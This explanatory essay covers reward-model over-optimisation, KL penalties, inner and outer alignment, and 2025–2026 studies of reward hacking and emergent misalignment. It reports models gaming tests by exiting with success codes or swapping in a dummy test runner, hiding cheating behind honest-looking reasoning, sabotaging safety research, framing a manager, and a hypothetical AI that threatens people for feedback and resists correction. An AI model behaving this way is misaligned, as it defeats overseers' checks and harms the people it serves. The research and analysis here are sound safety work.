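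For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided that no two answers tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 3.17 for the best of 64, and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The main term is log n because choosing the best of n answers is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of them. Generating ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats, so designers who want to optimise much further use reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats in settings such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall.

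### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the founding measurement of over-optimisation against reward models. Plotting the whole curve with human judges would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so they used a model instead. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion adjustable numbers, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used its choices to train and test smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion adjustable numbers. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

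The gold score rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly the decline offsets that rise. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, which means a KL divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 answers to choose from. At d = 5 the score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

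Larger reward models gave better gold scores. β fell smoothly as size increased, and the researchers could predict the height of the peak from the size of the reward model. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the large reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, whereas going through the same comparisons four times did not help.

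A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered much more than model size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

The design measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. If both models gave high scores to confident nonsense, the gold score would rise as the answers got worse. The reward models were also built alike and may have shared errors that people would not make. Gao and colleagues thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

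### How a good predictor can do harm

An example from Gans shows how a reward that predicts quality well can still make the results worse. A chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | Chance it is acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which answer C has a lot of. Across the chatbot's ordinary output, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, much higher than the 0.60 between sucrose and people's liking for strawberries. A designer who tested the reward on a sample of answers would probably be pleased with it.

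Best-of-n sampling with this reward gives the following averages:

| Answers to choose from | Average reward | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 74.3% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 84.4% |
| 19 | 0.626 | 74.1% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 53.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.640 | 40.0% |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A. Once B has almost gone, selection can raise the reward further only by replacing A with C. The reward column doesn't show this turning point. The correlation was high because C was rare, but selection makes C common.

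### Later measurements

Some training methods adjust the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation happens there too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the chatbot's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In the same paper, correcting for length did not cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

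The rise and fall is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments.

They explain this geometrically. All the ways an agent can behave form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the agent's behaviour in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face and then, after turning, along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rise on the way to the first face. After each turn, the true reward may start to fall, though this is less likely when the angle is small. The plant in the breeding example reached such a face when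 it ran out of spare resources.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much difference the number of comparisons makes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the designer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

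Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula also suggests that K should grow in step with log M, because a smaller limit wastes some of the data and there is no more information for a larger one to use.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the gold model's choices contained no errors, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, while a straight line in M explained only about half. The pattern held almost as well when random noise reversed a third of the choices. The exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns, because log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model about equally well.

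The theory explains the ceiling but doesn't explain why further optimisation can make answers worse. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the reward model gives every answer its expected true value, so optimising it never does harm. Real reward models make errors, and optimisation can favour the answers they overrate. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human raters, and they selected among ready-made answers instead of training a chatbot.

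### The KL penalty

Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by charging the chatbot for moving away from its starting version. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the charge. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0.5, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rivals. An answer that the starting model would almost never give needs a very high reward to become common.

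In Gans's three-answer example, acceptability peaks at about 86% when the penalty strength λ is near 0.035, and drops below its starting level when λ is less than about 0.008. The designer can't find the right λ from the rewards alone, because the average reward rises every time λ falls.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped no more than stopping training sooner. The gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved, with or without the penalty. At any given distance, the penalty raised the small reward model's score without measurably raising the gold score. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

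Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one answer in a million has a reward above 1,000. A chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If one answer in a trillion has a reward above a million, giving those answers once in 100,000 tries achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. The average reward can therefore rise arbitrarily high while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and people see no improvement because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

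If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the share of answers above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, so the penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

The reward models they examined did not seem prone to this kind of failure. They searched for strings of text that one model would overrate, and the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have taken 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They also note that training may not find the harmful solutions even where they exist, and that capping the reward rules out this kind of failure. But a cap does not guarantee that a reward is safe. The rewards in Gans's example never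 exceed 0.64, and optimising them still nearly halves the share of acceptable answers.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop training if the designer can estimate the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the fastest possible gain. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. Beyond that point, some true reward within the allowed angle would begin to fall.

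In their simulated worlds, the rule prevented every drop, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the kind of world, and tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

For a chatbot, the hard part is choosing the angle θ. If the designer sets it too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they set it too large, training stops almost at once. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind the reward model. The rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large system.

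### Several reward models at once

A designer can train several reward models and distrust any answer that they score very differently. Suppose three models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.5, 1.0 and 4.5. Both answers average 2.0. If the designer uses the lowest score instead, the first answer gets 1.9 and the second only 0.5, so the chatbot gains little from an answer that only one model rates highly.

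This group of models, or ensemble, helps only where the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from raters who favour long answers, all three will rate long answers higher. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, and cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Neth makes the similar but more general point that a whole set of proxies can leave out the same quality if nobody can measure it.

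### Updating the proxy

A designer can also change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work in the same kind of model in which a fixed proxy does harm. For each quality, the designer calculates how much value a little more of it adds per unit of resources. The proxy then covers only the qualities with the highest and lowest figures, and the rest stay constant until the next update.

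Suppose a plant has sugar, aroma and firmness of 6, 2 and 2.83, which uses its whole budget of 48 and makes it worth 10.83. At these levels, sugar adds the least value per unit of resources and aroma adds the most. Selecting for sugar plus aroma, with firmness held constant, brings both to 4.47 and raises the plant's worth to 11.77. Firmness now adds the most value per unit, so the next proxy might be sugar plus firmness, which raises the plant's worth to 11.96. Further rounds bring it closer to the maximum of 12.

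Neth objects that the method needs measurements that the designer lacked, which is why they used a proxy. The designer has to measure every quality at some point, know how much each contributes to true value, and keep qualities constant while they are not being measured. A breeder who could do all that could select for flavour directly.

Chatbot developers use a less demanding version, which doesn't require a list of qualities. They collect fresh human comparisons of the chatbot's current answers and train a new reward model on them. If answer C has become common, raters now see it often and can mark it down, provided they can see what is wrong with it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or 1.39βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same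 from round to round, which they did not test. The extra rounds also would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

### A stopping rule

Neth suggests a rule that a designer can follow with only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when results start to get worse, and looks for a better proxy before continuing.

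A chatbot's designer could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Judges who play no part in training the reward model would compare each new copy's answers with those of the best copy so far, without knowing which is which. If the new copy didn't win clearly, the designer would stop training and keep the earlier one. If people would prefer the new copy 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they would prefer it 55% of the time, the designer needs about 780.

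This rule will sometimes stop training that was still helping, because a small improvement can look like a tie. The formulas of Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain missed by stopping early would often be modest. A designer who stops at a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak already has 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. Going to four times the KL divergence at the peak loses the whole gain with best-of-n and more than a third of it with reinforcement learning, and the losses keep growing beyond that.

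The designer also gives up any guarantee of finding the best result, because quality might dip and then recover, and the rule would stop training at the dip. If the first stretch of training makes the model worse, the designer is left with the starting model despite the effort spent on judging.

The judges have to notice the decline, too. If they like flattery as much as the original raters did, they will keep voting for the more flattering copy. Judges with more time, more expertise or access to the correct answers would be a better check, but they cost more. Comparing answers also misses harm that appears only later, as when a user follows bad advice and sees the result after several months.

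## Checking what the trained system learned from the loss

A designer who has chosen good terms, weighted them sensibly and stopped training in time still doesn't know what the model has learned. Very different models can reach the same training loss, as the detectors of white trays and of ripe berries did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a famous case from reinforcement learning, where an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training, so a designer has to move the coin to find out which of them the agent has learned.

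### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers often distinguish outer alignment, the match between the loss and the designer's goal, from inner alignment, the match between the loss and whatever the trained model pursues. The boat that circled a lagoon for points was an outer failure, because the score it pursued so well rewarded the wrong thing. The coin agent was an inner failure, because the reward was for the coin and the agent pursued something else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses similar failures under the names specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

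The original definition of inner alignment covered only models that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. A tray detector doesn't search for anything, but writers now apply the term to simpler models too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in an interview that you can't generally look at a finished system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan: write an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has adopted that objective.

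### The loss as a chisel

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks this plan makes the problem harder than it needs to be. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares the loss to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Each training step changes the model a little, and the resulting model is what matters. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Rewarding lifted paws is a poor statement of the trainer's goal, but it helps the dog learn to stand.

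Designers already train on losses that differ from what they want to minimise, such as cross-entropy instead of the number of mistakes. The chest X-ray networks are a stronger example. Training them on the weighted loss the hospital cared about gave worse results on that loss than applying the weights after training.

Turner also argues that designers should not seek a perfect loss. Suppose a designer wants a system that makes diamonds, but builds one whose goal is to maximise how many diamonds an expert expects from its plans. That system has a reason to look for plans the expert overrates, and the better it is at searching, the harder the expert must be to fool. Turner is 95% confident that graders of real-world plans will have weaknesses of this kind that a superintelligent system can find. A system whose goal is to make diamonds gains nothing from fooling the expert, since that produces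 no diamonds. Turner therefore recommends that designers ask which motives each reward is likely to strengthen.

The main evidence for this view comes from people. The human brain has circuits that reward things such as sweet food, but people don't live to maximise the activity of those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is an extreme example. Turner also cites a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. She found the stimulation so pleasant that she spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. If inner alignment means caring about reward, human values are a failure of inner alignment, which Turner thinks is a good thing.

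This shows that training by reward can produce values other than reward, but not that a designer can choose which values. Turner regards predicting how a model will generalise from its training as the central unsolved problem. An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the narrower, experimentally testable claim that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

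### How training can teach the flaw

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives a reason to worry about the flaws in a reward anyway. He considers a hypothetical future AI that learns somewhat as the brain does. One part of it learns how the world works, and another keeps adjusting what it wants to match the reward more closely. If the reward includes people's feedback, and the AI finds that it can get better feedback by threatening people, then the adjustment pushes it towards wanting to threaten them. Byrnes argues that the longer the adjustment runs, the more of these loopholes the AI will want to exploit.

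This resembles overfitting, but Byrnes doesn't expect the usual fixes for overfitting to work, because the system in the example has learned its reward correctly. More data would only teach it the loopholes better.

The designer could stop adjusting the system's desires before they fit the loopholes. Those desires would then depend on which experiences the system happened to have first, and it would have to apply half-formed ideas of good and bad to situations unlike any in its training. A capable system might also protect its desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he doesn't start wanting them. That would help if the system's desires were good, but if they were bad, the system could prevent the designer from correcting them. Byrnes considers both stopping early and continuing to adjust the desires to be bad options, and has no solution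 to this dilemma.

Both positions treat reward as something that changes a model, but they differ over how closely the model's motives end up matching it. If bad behaviour scores well when the model tries it, training makes that behaviour more likely, but training can correct it if it scores badly. Turner's argument therefore lowers the standard for a loss, which needn't be right about every conceivable outcome but should be right about the things a model will try while it is learning. The boat-race score failed to meet even this lower standard, because it rewarded bad behaviour that the model tried during training.

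### Why a trained model never fully satisfies its loss

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, even if the objective is exactly right. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Here L is the average loss on all the cases the model will meet. The breeder's rule is "predicted score = w × sugar reading". The best possible predictor of any form might have an average squared error of 1.0, while the best rule of the breeder's form might have an error of 1.8, because no value of w can account for aroma. The difference of 0.8 is the approximation error. The value of w that best fits the hundred training berries might have an error of 1.9 on berries in general, which adds an estimation error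 of 0.1. If the breeder stops training slightly before reaching that value, the error might be 2.0, which adds an optimisation error of 0.1.

Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most consequential, because a finite sample changes the target of training. Far more models fit a finite sample than make the best possible predictions everywhere. Larger samples narrow the choice of model but don't settle it.

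The claim that the shortfall is never exactly zero is weak by itself, since a classifier that makes one mistake in a million also falls short. Maier and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that developers must limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can find in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. This conclusion assumes that strong optimisation will probably cause severe harm. The theorems on proxies show that it can, but whether it does depends on where the errors lie and how large they get. The division into three errors is useful without that conclusion, because it gives a designer reasons to doubt both Turner's hope that a model will learn the goal and Byrnes's fear that it will learn the exact reward, since it may learn neither.

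### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat for a higher score. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models could pass the tests by cheating, for example by exiting the program with the code for success before any test had run, or by returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The researchers had described such tricks to the models, either in their instructions or in synthetic documents used in earlier training.

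According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tests also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. Some sabotaged research on AI safety. The tests did not reward any of these other behaviours. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

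Replications in 2026 have had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that cheating was easy to produce. All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, even though the instructions also asked them not to use those tricks. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, Olmo 7B misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average, mostly because of a single test. In that test, the model works for a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has the opportunity to frame one. Olmo framed a manager 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions.

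Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model close to its starting point, could make cheating harder to detect. With a higher penalty, models more often wrote reasoning about how to solve the problem honestly and then cheated. This finding is based on a few training runs. If it holds more widely, a designer who relies on reading a model's reasoning could miss the cheating.

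Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a more varied set of tasks without telling them about any tricks. Both models found many tricks anyway, and one replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet their misbehaviour scores were about zero on the Anthropic study's six tests of wider misbehaviour, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

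Their models didn't seem to pursue reward in general, either. In one maze task, a model could find and exploit the file that calculated its reward. The models rarely looked for the file, but when they did, they found and exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had probably taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. This fits Turner's claim that agents won't primarily value reward, though the training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a stronger drive. Both models were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, as they had done so in separate experiments that trained them on written examples of bad behaviour.

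Jose and Stastny reproduced Anthropic's result more clearly with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Byrnes's concern fits the cheating in these studies, since models trained on a flawed score usually learned to exploit the flaw. The score helps much less in predicting what else they learned. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not associate cheating with being bad as strongly as Anthropic's Claude does. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that synthetic documents about cheating may have led models to treat it as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. Neither explanation has been decisively tested yet, but both depend on what the model had learned before the reward was applied.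 Different models can learn different things from similar training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after training on one set of exploits, Qwen models used new exploits more often only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

### Changing the instructions instead of the loss

If a model's existing associations affect what it learns, a designer may be able to change what it learns without changing the score. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then removing that instruction when people use the model.

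Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples, the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

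Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. The cross-entropy formula shows how this could work. Treat the language of the answer as a single choice, and suppose the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The loss on a Spanish answer falls from 4.6 to 0.05. The size of the gradient on the model's score for Spanish is one minus the probability of Spanish, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes the model towards them.

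Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model on programs that passed the visible test by storing its answer and would fail on other inputs. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write exactly that kind of program made the model cheat less once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt.

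Inoculation is sensitive to wording. In a task where the model learned to agree with users' sums, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the effect. The designer also has to know which bad behaviour to name. In two of six models, inoculation increased the tendency to misbehave when asked.

Recontextualisation extends inoculation to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples. The model can write an answer under one instruction, and the training step can then treat that answer as a response to a different instruction, such as one that permits cheating. Wichers and colleagues credit Azarbal and colleagues (2025) with applying inoculation here by varying the prompts. The 2025 paper's title states that recontextualisation "mitigates specification gaming without modifying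 the specification".

Anthropic's study also tested inoculation with reinforcement learning. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Jose and Stastny got the same result. Their inoculated models learned to cheat but scored about the same on tests of misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, though they tried each instruction in only one run of a small model.

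These results are some of the best evidence for Turner's view of the loss, because the scoring rule stayed the same but the resulting models behaved differently. They don't show that a flawed score is harmless. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, inoculation limited how far the models generalised from the cheating that the score rewarded, but they still learned to cheat.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

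Inoculation can also hide misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, which is closer to reinforcement learning, similar but harmless instructions had no such effect.

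The problem also occurs without inoculation. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. This mix of good and bad examples taught the model to misbehave when a prompt related to fish. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip.

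Changing a model's beliefs before training, instead of its instructions during training, did not prevent this in an experiment by Jose and Stastny. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents they had written, which described cheating on tests as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. What a model writes about its beliefs is therefore poor evidence of how further training will affect it.

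*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports another attempt, based on an invented word. Misbehaviour on familiar kinds of test rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox.

### What to test besides the loss

Unfamiliar inputs are most informative when they separate things that always occurred together in training. For the berry detector, that means photographing ripe berries on dark trays and unripe ones on white trays. Wichers and colleagues did this with restaurant reviews. In their training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. They reversed the pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly. A random sample of new reviews from the original source would have shown much less about what the model had learned.

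A designer should also create situations in which satisfying the proxy and serving the goal require different actions, because otherwise good results don't show which one the model learned to do. Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests do this, since a program can pass them only by being wrong. The designer of a chatbot could have users confidently state a false belief, so that agreeing would please them but correcting them would help them.

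The designer can then repeat each task without the score and compare the results. A programming model could get the same tasks without tests, and people could judge whether its programs do what the user asked. If it still writes programs that work only on the examples in the request, it has learned to cheat even without a score. If it stops, it may start again wherever it can guess how its work will be measured. Yudelson and Ivanov found that models cheated readily when there was a clear or guessable reward, but the same models showed almost no bad behaviour when there wasn't one.

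Tests should look like ordinary use. Golechha and colleagues found that telling misaligned models they were being evaluated reduced their misbehaviour more than telling them to act ethically did, though the differences were small and came from only two models. Some tests should also imitate the training, with the same format, subject and instructions, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour in such tests that the standard questions had missed.

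The designer has to test the particular model that people will use, because repeating the training can produce one that behaves differently. Two Olmo 7B models whose training differed only in its random starting point framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Rare behaviour also takes many attempts to find. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled its original training. At that rate, a designer would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.
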